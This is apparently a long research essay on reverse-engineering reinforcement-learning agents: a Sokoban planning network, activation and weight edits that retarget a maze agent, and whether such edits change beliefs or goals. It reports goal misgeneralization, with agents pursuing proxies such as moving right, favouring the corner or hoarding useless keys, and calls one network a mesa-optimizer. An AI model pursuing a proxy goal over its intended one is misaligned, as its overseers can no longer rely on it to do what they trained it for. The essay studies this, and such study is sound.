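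5. The channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. At the box's square, "down" wins. The team call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

The agent channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. In this level the agent is already above the box and can push it down immediately.

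Segments take time to grow, which helps explain why agents needed to wait before they could solve levels with long corridors. On one 20 × 20 level, segments reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Tests of backtracking and selection

The team tested the winner-takes-all mechanism on a level with two equally good routes, one going down first and the other right. Both routes were active at the start, but one soon suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

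They first tested backtracking on the 20 × 20 level. A segment growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight until it hit a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the fork, and the other branch grew until it completed the route. When they forced the values near the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall.

They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels. In each case, part of a plan next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its strength in one step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling the competition between directions. That is plausible, but about half of the short-term cases still lack a tested explanation.

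Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes alters the plan. They analyzed only one trained network in detail. They are fairly confident that the analysis applies to other DRCs of this size trained on Sokoban, because several teams have independently trained such networks and found similar abilities, but they say they can't prove it.

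### Larger boards

The team used their account to improve the network on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 boards it trained on. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its final layers accept only 10 × 10. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the final layers with a small model that reads the next action from the last convolutional layer. The small model chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, and the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, the modified network solved every board up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, regardless of how much computation time it had.

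The values in the path channels weaken as a segment gets longer, and beyond 10–15 squares the plan fades away. Training never required longer segments, so the kernels are only strong enough for small boards.

The team therefore multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, without further training. They call this weight steering. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level that it had previously failed to solve. A multiplier of 1.4 was too large for that level. The plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

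A simple calculation suggests why the multiplier has to be chosen so carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that each extension keeps 80% of the previous square's value, so 11% remains after ten squares. Weights 1.2 times as large would keep 96% per square, leaving 66% after ten. Weights 1.4 times as large would increase the value by 12% per square, more than tripling it after ten, and a segment might then grow too strong for negative values to remove. The real network is more complicated because it limits how large activations can get.

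Weight steering extends the network's plans without changing their goal. It edits weights rather than activations and needs no retraining.

### Which path wins

The strength of a path determines whether the network keeps it, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each option is. This revises their view from 2024, when they looked for signs that the network compares the values of different plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search that way.

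The comparison is imperfect because the path channels don't take a path's length into account, while the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The team set the network's memory to contain two unfinished paths for one box, 13 and 7 squares long. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path, because that path reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter path. It seems to choose short paths mainly because they usually reach the target first.

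The team conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They say that its value function differs from the reward only in benign ways. They are a little more cautious in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where they claim to have found "sort of a value function". When they released the network in 2024, they also noted in *Pacing Outside the Box* that it might not behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that consistently chooses whatever scores highest by some fixed measure.

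The caution seems justified. The path channels rank routes to a target, but nobody has found anything in them that encodes the value of having a box on a target.

### Where the targets enter

In the picture the network receives, each square of the board is one pixel, and targets have their own colour. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the picture into a grid of activations e, which goes to all three memory layers at every tick. Each of these layers computes four sets of values, called gates, and combines them into its new memory. One gate is

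o = tanh(U ∗ e + V ∗ h₁ + W ∗ h₂ + b).

Here ∗ means sliding a kernel over the grid, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. U, V and W are kernels, and b is a constant for each channel. The term h₁ comes from the layer below (for the first layer, from the last layer), and h₂ is the layer's own output from the previous tick. The other gates have the same inputs, so e carries information about the targets directly into every gate of every layer.

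The network uses this information in at least three ways. It starts segments that grow backward from the targets, stops segments when they reach a target, and sets the values of the entity channels. One of these channels responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions as well as to targets. The team described it in their notes as very important because ablating it changed the outcome on 18 of 20 levels. Another channel seems to mark boxes and targets that the agent still has to deal with.

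All these signals describe the board. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be in the weights, spread over the many kernels that start paths at targets, extend them towards boxes and stop them when they arrive. The network plans for each box separately, so no single part of this mechanism has to represent the whole task.

This inference rests on an incomplete account. The team can't explain why segments tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10–15 squares away instead of spreading in every direction. They also haven't labelled 21 channels. These could include a more compact signal for the goal, although the team doubt that any of them affects the agent's moves except through the path channels.

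### Giving the network a false target

The circuit suggests several ways to attempt a location swap, but these are only proposals, since Taufeeque and colleagues don't report editing the network to treat a floor square as a target. In the small level above, the experimenter might try to move the target to row 2, column 4. If the swap worked, the agent would walk round to the left of the box, push it right two squares and leave it there.

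The most reliable edit would be to the encoder's output, because the encoder is linear. If x is the real picture, x′ is the same picture with the target moved, and K is the encoder's combined kernel, then

E(x′) − E(x) = K ∗ (x′ − x).

Adding this difference to the activations turns E(x) into exactly E(x′), so the rest of the network would receive the same input as if someone had repainted the picture. The edit should therefore work about as well as the network does on any new level, but we would learn nothing about goals from it that we couldn't learn by repainting the picture.

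Editing the entity channels would be more informative. At every tick, the experimenter would erase the real target from these channels and mark the false one. The encoder would still send the real target's position to every layer, so segments would keep growing from it. If the box went to the false target anyway, the entity channels must strongly influence where boxes go. If it didn't, the real target's signal might have been stronger.

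A third option is to activate "box right" in row 2, column 3 by hand, which would start a backward segment there. The extension kernels might well connect this segment to the box. But nothing would mark the false target as a place to stop, so the network might push the box on to column 5. The experimenter would also have supplied the last move, so this is closer to editing a plan than to moving a target.

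Taufeeque and colleagues tried, mostly without success, to change which target the agent fills next. But they edited only one square, and the encoder kept supplying the positions of all the real targets. Their result is therefore weak evidence that changing the target signal everywhere would fail.

### Why a new objective would need new weights

If the new objective were to keep boxes off the targets, deleting the target signal would only leave the network without a destination. Reversing its sign might send negative values back along the routes into each target, and the network would then avoid those routes. But no positive values would lead it to take a box anywhere else, and it would be processing signals it never encountered in training.

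An experimenter could achieve some new objectives by relabelling squares. To get boxes into corners, for example, they could mark the corners as targets on every board. But the experimenter would have worked out which squares satisfy the new objective, and the network would still be taking boxes to whatever squares the target signal marks. Relabelling also wouldn't work for an objective that has no destination for boxes, such as having the agent itself stand on a target.

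For the network to apply a new rule to any board by itself, the kernels would have to treat the features of the board differently. An activation edit can imitate such a change. If U′ is a new version of the kernel U, then

U′ ∗ e = U ∗ e + (U′ − U) ∗ e,

so adding the last term to the gate's input has the same effect as installing U′. But that term depends on e, so the experimenter has to compute it again for every picture, using the new weights. In effect, the edit is a weight change carried out by hand. An edit that stays the same on every board, like the constants added in Heist, could produce a new objective only if the network already contained some switch for it.

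In principle, an experimenter could give the network a new objective by rewriting the kernels directly, but this would be much harder than weight steering, which multiplies V and W by a single number and leaves U unchanged. The experimenter would have to change which features start and stop the paths in four gates in each of three layers, and probably in the kernels that read the entity channels as well.

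An agent trained on more than one objective might be easier to redirect. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes an agent whose training alternated rapidly between two very similar objectives. The agent earned high rewards on both, which the researcher took as a sign that it might have modular representations for them. The researcher planned to edit these representations, perhaps to give the agent an objective it had never trained on. Even if that works, it won't show that training on a single reward produces representations that can be edited this way.

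## Do these edits change what the agent wants or where it believes its target is?

A high value in channel 55 can send the mouse to an empty square, but a commenter on the original post by Mini and colleagues questioned whether this has anything to do with the mouse's goal. The team had described the channel as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter thought it at least as likely that the channel simply encodes a belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, as an agent's model of the maze should, whereas its desire for cheese should stay the same.

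Two members of the team defended their description. Peli Grietzer argued mainly that each cheese-tracking channel seems to set off its own pursuit of cheese, so it does more than record a location. Alexander Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as retargeting its motivation. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a region of the maze, which is the cheese's region whenever there is cheese. He added that any motivation will turn out to consist of mechanical steps that don't individually look like motivation, so people will always be tempted to ask where the motivation really is.

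The commenter accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs gives much control. Getting a cheese-seeking agent to open a door requires convincing it that there is cheese behind the door. Getting it to put red balls in a blue basket would take an elaborate set of false beliefs, and a clever agent with complicated plans might respond to them unpredictably. Editing the agent's values, if it has a separate part for them, would be more reliable. Turner agreed that belief edits wouldn't scale in this way, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

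Turner's definition is reasonable, but the edit counts as a change of motivation partly because the definition treats the location signal as motivation. It leaves open whether an experimenter could change anything in the network to make the mouse seek something other than cheese. The commenter's distinction between beliefs and values is useful for that question, although it assumes that the two are separate.

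### Three readings and what they predict

On the belief reading, the edited mouse still seeks cheese but has the wrong location for it. On the goal reading, it now seeks the edited square, whether or not there is cheese there. On the pull reading, a high value in the channel makes moves towards that place more likely, without involving a belief or a goal. This pull would have to follow the corridors, because the edited mouse walks around walls to reach its target.

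The readings make different predictions about an agent that can discover that its target is empty:

| Reading | The agent arrives and finds nothing | Real cheese is in view | The edit stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | It leaves and searches elsewhere | It treats the false cheese and the real cheese alike | It keeps coming back, because the edit restores the belief |
| Goal | It stays | It ignores the real cheese | It stays |
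| Pull | It hovers nearby | It follows the stronger pull | It hovers nearby |

We can't tell whether the edit changes what the mouse wants or where it believes its target is by watching what it does when it arrives. The picture shows the whole maze, so the mouse can see from the start that the target is empty. The network has no memory, so what the mouse finds at the target can affect its later moves only through the current picture. The experimenters also reapply the edit at every step, which would restore a false belief as fast as the mouse could correct it.

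During training, episodes ended at the cheese, so the network never had to choose a move after arriving. Whether the edited mouse stays at its target or wanders off may therefore be an accident.

The mouse's behaviour when real cheese is in view is more informative. In three mazes that Mini and colleagues display, the edited mouse went to the false target and ignored the real cheese. The goal reading predicts this, but the other two readings can also explain it. The edit wrote a value about nine times higher than channel 55 normally reaches, so it could have created either a very strong pull towards the wrong place or very strong evidence of cheese there.

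The places where the edit fails are harder to reconcile with the goal reading. The edited mouse tends to ignore false targets far from the top-right corner, much as the unedited mouse ignores real cheese there. If the edit had given the mouse a new goal of reaching one particular square, it isn't obvious why the mouse would still ignore squares far from the corner. On the belief reading, the mouse should treat false cheese like real cheese, and so sometimes ignore it. The pull reading also fits, since the corner would have its own pull.

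Turning the edit off doesn't show whether it created a false belief, a new goal or a pull, because the mouse's network has no memory and would lose any of them equally fast. In an agent with memory, an experimenter could make the edit once and see whether its effect lasts. A false belief that the target is in a certain square should disappear when the agent sees that the square is empty, but a new goal of reaching that square should survive, because the agent can still want to be there.

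### Hiding the cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector, which is the difference between activations with and without cheese, allows a more direct comparison. If the subtraction stops the network from detecting the cheese, the mouse should behave as it would with no cheese in the picture. Grietzer proposed that the subtraction has this effect, but only at one location.

To check this, Mini and colleagues compared the mouse's preferred moves throughout a maze under the two conditions. The moves matched in two of the mazes they display but not in a third, and they report a few mazes like the third. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation to what the subtraction does. They also relate it to earlier work by Hilton and others, who used small edits to blind a CoinRun agent to objects in the game.

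The two matches are weaker evidence for the belief reading than they might seem. A mouse that had stopped wanting cheese would take the same route as one that couldn't see it, because cheese doesn't block the corridors or affect the mouse in any other way.

Moving the cheese helps test whether the edit changes what the mouse wants or where it believes the cheese is. As the transfers between mazes showed, the vector works only when the cheese is close to its original position. A mouse that had lost its desire for cheese should ignore it everywhere, but this mouse still pursues cheese elsewhere, as it would if it were blind to cheese only in that area. This is good evidence that the subtraction doesn't remove a general desire for cheese. However, it could remove either the belief that cheese is there or a local pull, since both would produce the same behavior.

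The mismatch in the third maze isn't strong evidence against blindness, because a vector computed at the start square may not fit the activations elsewhere in the maze. Computing a new vector at each square wouldn't settle this, because the arithmetic would then guarantee a match.

Another commenter suggested repeating the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels erases it from the picture, and the commenter expected the edit to work much the same way in later layers as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. If the edit stopped working at some layer, that would be where the network starts to plan its moves. This is a good idea, but the edit could also fail in a later layer because the vector matches poorly away from the start square.

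### The top-right vector

The top-right vector's effect is harder to explain as a change in belief, because the corner has no visible object for the mouse to have a false belief about. If adding the vector raises the corner's priority, as Mini and colleagues suggest, it comes closer to changing a goal than the cheese vector does.

But the mouse can have beliefs about walls as well as cheese. The vector comes from a maze with an open path to the corner, so adding it might make the network process the original maze as if that path were open there too. The mouse would then go up because it falsely believes the route is open, not because it likes the corner more.

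An experimenter could test which of these the edits change by building several mazes that make the corner more attractive in different ways. If a vector from a maze with an open path to the corner had the same effect as one from a maze that attracts the mouse there for another reason, the two might share a signal for the corner's priority. If each vector worked only where its particular change to the walls made sense, the vectors would look more like false perceptions. The existing results don't include this comparison, although the vector that drew the mouse to the centre of a larger maze fits best with the idea that the edit makes a location more attractive.

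### The same behaviour fits many goals

Part of the difficulty is that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who is trying to infer a person's preferences. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

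p(R) = π.

The planner p includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to work out both p and the reward R.

Suppose the mouse is at a fork with the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, and it goes right. Each of these accounts explains its choice:

| How the mouse decides | Reward for the cheese | Reward for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the option with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
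| It takes the option with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| It goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| It seeks the higher reward but thinks the cheese is on the right | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows follow constructions that Armstrong and Mindermann use in their proof. The last row adds a false belief, which in their framework is part of the planner. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because their result holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

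Choosing the simplest account is unlikely to yield a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Every account must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The accounts in the first three rows come close to this minimum because a short program can construct each of them from the policy. A realistic account of someone's desires and biases is usually longer, and reversing both the desires and the planning gives an opposite account of about the same length.

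This part of the argument is less rigorous because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they argue only that the result should hold for reasonable languages. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how people go wrong, and can't derive all of these assumptions from behaviour.

The same ambiguity affects an edit. Suppose the unedited mouse has the policy π = p(R), and the edit changes it to π′. The edit may have changed the reward, so that π′ = p(R′), or it may have changed the planner, perhaps by introducing a false belief, so that π′ = p′(R). Testing the mouse in more mazes would describe π′ more completely, but it wouldn't determine which explanation is right.

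*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* links channel 121 to the mouse's mistaken moves upward. How to interpret those mistakes depends on what the channel encodes. It may encode a belief that the cheese is up, which is reliable in mazes like those used in training but often false elsewhere. Or it may encode a preference for the corner, which happened to match the cheese's position during training.

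Researchers who look inside the network have an advantage over Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because they can find out which signals depend on the cheese and which moves depend on those signals. But they still need to decide what makes a signal a belief or a goal. A sensible rule is that beliefs change quickly in response to observations, while goals are more stable. By this rule, channel 55 is closer to a belief, because it follows the cheese from one picture to the next. The tendency to approach whatever the channel marks is in the weights, which stay the same.

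### Reading goals from weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular model of goals fits a system.

One of their examples is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other for reaching cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one trying to find it. In the original experiments, the experimenters removed the cheese before measuring the retargeting scores, so although those scores can show that the edited mouse tends towards a chosen square, they can't show whether it still wants cheese.

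Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal can depend on things outside the agent. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. The environment then helps make cheese its goal, so no signal inside the mouse would fully specify that goal. This is a fair warning against labelling a channel too precisely, but an experimenter can still test the channel's role by adding other yellow objects and checking whether the channel tracks them and whether the mouse follows them too.

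They support their argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task's data came from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions, chosen so that a straight boundary could separate the classes. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both kinds did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable test.

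Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. They concede that their choice of classifiers might explain the failure, but consider this unlikely because linear and non-linear classifiers gave the same result.

It can be hard to tell what a network does from its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. It turns an input of 1 into 6 if the weights are (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and into −6 if they are (2, −3) or (−2, 3). No straight line on a graph of the weights separates these two groups, so a linear classifier can't sort all four networks correctly, but running each network once is enough to tell them apart. A non-linear classifier could also solve this small case, but larger networks can have vastly more equivalent arrangements of weights.

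Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is therefore weak evidence about activations in trained agents. They compared different networks, in which the same weight may do different jobs. The mouse experiments recorded what a single network computed from particular pictures, and channel 55 had the same position and connections in every run. Rajcic and Søgaard's networks also sorted points into classes and took no actions, so "goal" there means only the task a network had learned. Their result is more relevant to finding a goal in one agent and then looking for it in the same place in another. In Heist, the roles of individual channels changed even between saved versions from one training run.

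Rajcic and Søgaard's discussion of biology may be more relevant to these agents than their experiment. They cite a study by El-Gaby and others in which mice encoded their progress through a task, and they argue that an animal can reach a goal this way without representing the goal itself. The signals that mark unvisited regions in Heist could work similarly. If so, editing them would redirect the agent by changing its apparent progress, and the agent might have no separate goal representation for the edit to change.

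### Does the distinction apply to such a small network?

One could reply to the commenter's objection that the mouse's network is too simple to have separate beliefs and desires. Turner treats the location signal and the pursuit it triggers as parts of one motivation, which suggests a similar view.

Simplicity alone can't be the reason, because a thermostat is far simpler than a network with 3.5 million weights, yet its temperature reading and its setting are separate parts. A thermostat turns on the heating when the reading is below the setting. Raising the reading by two degrees therefore has the same effect on the heating as lowering the setting by the same amount, so the heating alone doesn't show which one someone changed. If the thermostat also displays the reading, the display will show the difference, because it depends only on the reading.

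The mouse's network may lack anything like the display. In training, it used the cheese's position to approach the cheese and never had to locate cheese and then avoid it. If the network uses a signal for only one purpose, "the cheese is there" and "go there" may be two descriptions of the same signal. The belief and pull readings would then differ mostly in wording. The goal reading would still be different because it claims that the edit replaced cheese with something else as what the mouse pursues, and the evidence doesn't require that.

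Alongside the action probabilities, the existing network estimates how much reward is still to come, and this estimate is the only other output that could use the signal. If editing channel 55 in a maze without cheese raised the estimate, the edit would have affected more than the mouse's moves, which would be evidence against the view that it merely pulls the mouse toward a square. The experimenter would first have to check that the estimate normally falls when the cheese is removed, because the network never encountered a maze without cheese in training. The test also wouldn't distinguish a false belief from a new goal, because an agent that valued the edited square might expect to gain from reaching it.

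### An experiment to separate the readings

Telling a false belief from a new goal requires an agent that uses the same information for opposite purposes. Tests on animals suggest how to separate the two. Moving the water in a rat's maze, an example from Abel and Ho, mainly changes what the rat needs to know. Letting the rat drink until it is no longer thirsty changes what it wants without moving the water.

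The equivalent for an artificial agent could use a lamp. Touching the cheese earns the agent 10 points when the lamp is off and loses the agent 10 points when it is on. Reaching an exit always earns 5 points and ends the episode. The reward rule stays fixed throughout training because the lamp is part of the state. The agent briefly sees the whole maze before each episode, but after that it sees only nearby squares, so it is given a memory. The mazes contain loops so that it can choose between routes. To do well, it has to remember where the cheese is whether the lamp is on or off, but approach it only when the lamp is off.

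After training, the experimenter would look for a signal that follows the cheese in both conditions, then edit it once so that it marks an empty square on the shortest route to the exit. The readings now predict different behaviour:

| Reading | Lamp off | Lamp on | After seeing that the square is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent goes to the square | The agent takes a detour around it | It drops the false belief |
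| Goal | The agent goes to the square | The agent goes to the square | It still tries to be there |
| Pull | The square attracts the agent | The square attracts the agent | The attraction lasts as long as the signal |

The lamp is the most important part of the test. If the agent avoids the square when the lamp is on, the edited signal encodes where the cheese is, and some other part of the network determines whether to approach it. The experimenter could then look for that part and edit it to make the agent approach cheese despite the lamp. That edit would be much closer to changing a goal, because the agent's information about the maze would stay correct.

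If the agent approaches the square in both conditions, the signal might be a goal or a pull that merely favours nearby squares. Closing the usual corridor would help to distinguish them. An agent with a goal should take the best remaining route, even if it first leads away from the square, whereas a pull would often leave the agent stuck behind the closed corridor. The experimenter should also repeat the edit at several layers, because it could change a belief in one layer and a goal in another. Early layers might encode the cheese's position in the same way whether the lamp is on or off, while later layers might combine that position with the lamp's state to mark a place to approach.

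## When does training on one reward make a goal separable?

The agent in the lamp experiment would have to track separately where the cheese is and whether to approach it, because both vary during its training. In the mouse's training, only the position of the cheese varied. This difference suggests that training favors a separate signal for something only if that thing changes, between episodes or within them, and the best move depends on it. The network may still not develop such a signal, but a small example shows how strongly training can favor one.

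### Counting what a policy has to store

Suppose an agent moves around an open 5 × 5 grid, one square up, down, left or right at a time, and earns its reward by reaching a target square that is always in the top-right corner. A list of 24 moves, one for each of the other squares, is a complete policy. So is the rule "go right to the last column, then up". Neither the list nor the rule contains a variable for the target's position, which is only implicit in the moves.

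Now suppose the target can be on any square. The agent can be on any of 25 squares and the target on any of the other 24, so a full list has 25 × 24 = 600 entries. Most of them are redundant. If the agent is at (x, y) and the target is at (u, v), the best move depends only on the displacement

d = (u − x, v − y).

Each component of d lies between −4 and 4, which gives 9 × 9 − 1 = 80 nonzero displacements. The agent can reach the target using only the sign of each component, by moving left or right until it is in the target's column and then up or down. Each component is positive, negative or zero, so there are 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 sign patterns, excluding the one where both are zero.

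| What the policy looks up | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent's square, with a fixed target | 24 |
| The agent's square and the target's square | 600 |
| The displacement | 80 |
| The signs of the displacement | 8 |

To use the list of eight, the agent has to compute u − x and v − y, so it needs the target's position in a form it can use from any square. Compression therefore favours a variable that stores the target's location. The agent learns one rule and applies it to whatever position the variable holds, instead of learning a separate set of moves for each target.

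The mouse's network probably compresses the full list into a short rule because the rule is quicker to learn. Lack of space can't be the main reason, because the network could easily store 600 entries. Practice on one sign pattern helps with all 50 to 100 pairs that share it, while practice on one entry of the full list doesn't help with the others. Walls make the advantage larger, because a network that keeps the target separate can use the same route-finding for every target.

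Networks often find compact rules when a long list would fit their training data equally well. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay mainly about whether AI systems will scheme against people, cites a network that was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems and generalised to ones it hadn't seen.

Compression doesn't determine whether the agent stores the target's position or only its displacement from the agent. If an experimenter holds a stored position at a chosen square, the agent goes there and stops. If the experimenter instead holds a stored displacement at "three squares to the right", the agent keeps going right until it reaches the edge. The mouse's cheese-tracking channels mark positions on the grid, but this may be partly due to the network's convolutional design.

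### How much the target has to move

Many cases fall between a fixed target and one that can be anywhere. Suppose the target is always somewhere in the top-right n × n squares of the open grid. An agent to the left of that region gets closer to every possible target by going right, and an agent below it does so by going up. The best move depends on the target's exact position only when the agent is inside the region.

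| Target region | Pairs of agent and target squares | Pairs with the agent inside the region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 × 2 | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 72 | 33.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 384 | 240 | 62.5% |
| 5 × 5 | 600 | 600 | 100% |

The agent therefore gains little by representing the target's position when the target moves only slightly. The figures would differ in a maze, because two neighbouring squares may be on branches that split a long way back. But tracking the target should still help least when the region is small.

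### The sister maze networks

The fifteen maze networks of Langosco and colleagues provide a natural test because they share a design and a reward but differ in the size of the cheese region, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained on the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Their regressions cover the other thirteen networks.

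The 1 × 1 network behaved as the argument predicts, since its cheese was always in the same position. The 2 × 2 network's behavior is more surprising, but it makes sense given how the software builds mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out that squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls, with coordinates counted from zero. In the 2 × 2 region, the corner is therefore open and the square diagonally next to it is a wall, so the cheese can only be in the corner or on one of the two squares beside it.

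The mouse has to cross one of those two squares to reach the corner. If the other is a wall, the mouse finds the cheese on the way, whatever it is aiming for. If both are open, the cheese is at most one step beyond the corner. A mouse that ignored the cheese and went to the corner would therefore find the cheese or end up beside it in every maze. The 3 × 3 region is the smallest in which going to the corner can leave the mouse many steps from the cheese. The 3 × 3 network is also the smallest that Mini and colleagues treat as pursuing cheese elsewhere.

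This fits the argument well but is weak evidence. Mini and colleagues mention the two exceptions in a single sentence and don't say how often each network went to the cheese. There is only one network for each region size, so a second 2 × 2 network might have behaved differently. The results for the larger regions are also weak evidence, because a network trained on the 15 × 15 region, for example, had often found cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Only the networks for the 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 regions had to go beyond their training to pursue it there.

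The comparison also concerns behaviour, and a network that doesn't pursue cheese may still represent where it is. The 1 × 1 network might well have channels that respond to yellow, perhaps because the cheese was a useful landmark for the corner. Nobody has reported looking for such channels or editing them to encode a false cheese position. If they existed but editing them had no effect, the network would represent the cheese's position without using it to choose its moves.

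Varying the target's position doesn't remove a location habit, either. Langosco and colleagues found that networks trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In regressions on the thirteen sister networks, each using about 550 mazes, the mouse was always less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner, even for the network trained on the 15 × 15 region.

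*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls a wild guess about the reason. The network may have first learned to go to the corner, then adjusted towards the cheese until it was accurate enough, without ever losing the older habit. This seems plausible, since training does not correct a habit that no longer reduces reward. Checking the behavior of versions of the network saved at different points in training would test the guess.

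Less variation was enough in CoinRun. When *Goal Misgeneralization* placed coins evenly across the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The main maze network was trained with cheese in a region that also spans a fifth of the largest mazes in each direction, yet it often ignores distant cheese. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the game as well as on the size of the region.

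### Why the objective doesn't need a variable

The argument for a target variable does not extend to the objective. Suppose a network did have a slot for its reward rule, so that its policy was π(a|s, R). Training uses only one rule, R₀. There is then a simpler policy with no slot,

π′(a|s) = π(a|s, R₀),

which makes the same moves and earns the same reward in every episode. Reward can't favour one over the other. Fixing the target's position in the same way would be costly, because the agent would go to the wrong square whenever the target moved.

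If the objective never varies during training, there is no reason to expect a network to form a separate representation of it, and there is some reason to expect the objective to merge with the rest of the computation. In Sokoban, for example, the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread over the kernels that extend and stop paths. A network trained on one reward could still represent its objective separately, since networks may contain many things that training didn't specifically reward.

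The same argument would apply to the objective if it varied. Suppose a lamp signals whether the agent on the open grid should approach the target or get away from it. A full list would now need 1,200 entries, but both tasks depend on the target's position, so a network could store the position once and use the lamp to decide whether to move toward it or away from it. Training would then favor a separate signal for these two objectives, but it would not similarly favor a network that could accept a third.

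Target types fall between locations and objectives. The mouse only sought cheese, so storing the type of its target would not have helped it. The Heist agent had to seek keys of different colours and then a gem, so tracking which came next would have helped. The results of the edits roughly fit this pattern. They partly changed the target location in the maze, may have changed the target type in Heist, and did not clearly change the objective of any agent trained on one reward. The last result is weak support because experimenters seldom tried to change the objective.

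### What one reward leaves undetermined

Even a perfectly clear reward rule may not determine what the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that make goal misgeneralization possible. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new setting. They expect networks to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

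In CoinRun, reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues separated the last two by letting the agent walk through the wall. The agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. It had therefore learned something closer to moving right than to reaching a particular place, so an experimenter looking for its target's location might find nothing to edit.

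The network also contained a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy, the part that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. The estimates were highest near the end of the level, and in the runs with the open wall they peaked just before the agent reached it. The critic thus assigned the highest value to being at the wall, while the policy tended to move the agent right. The two were trained together and shared the same convolutional layers, yet they responded to different proxies, which is hard to reconcile with both using a single goal signal.

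Evidence from the critic isn't conclusive, because the critic doesn't influence the agent's moves after training. The policy could still have its own goal signal, but editing what the critic values after training wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

For the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, the goal was ambiguous in a different way, between colour and shape. The line appeared at random positions, so location could not serve as a proxy, but it was always both yellow and diagonal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because of this ambiguity, the agent misgeneralized only if the designer meant it to seek lines. The agent strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which shows that it had learned to pursue colour over shape, but the reward did not favour either one.

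According to the case study, an agent moving at random also usually reaches one of the two objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of a goal. But chance would favour neither colour nor shape overall, so the agent's preference for the gem still needs explaining. The case study used only small 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends to make the two objects easier to compare.

In Keys and Chests, a modified version of Heist, the ambiguity is between a goal and the means to it. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to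 reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

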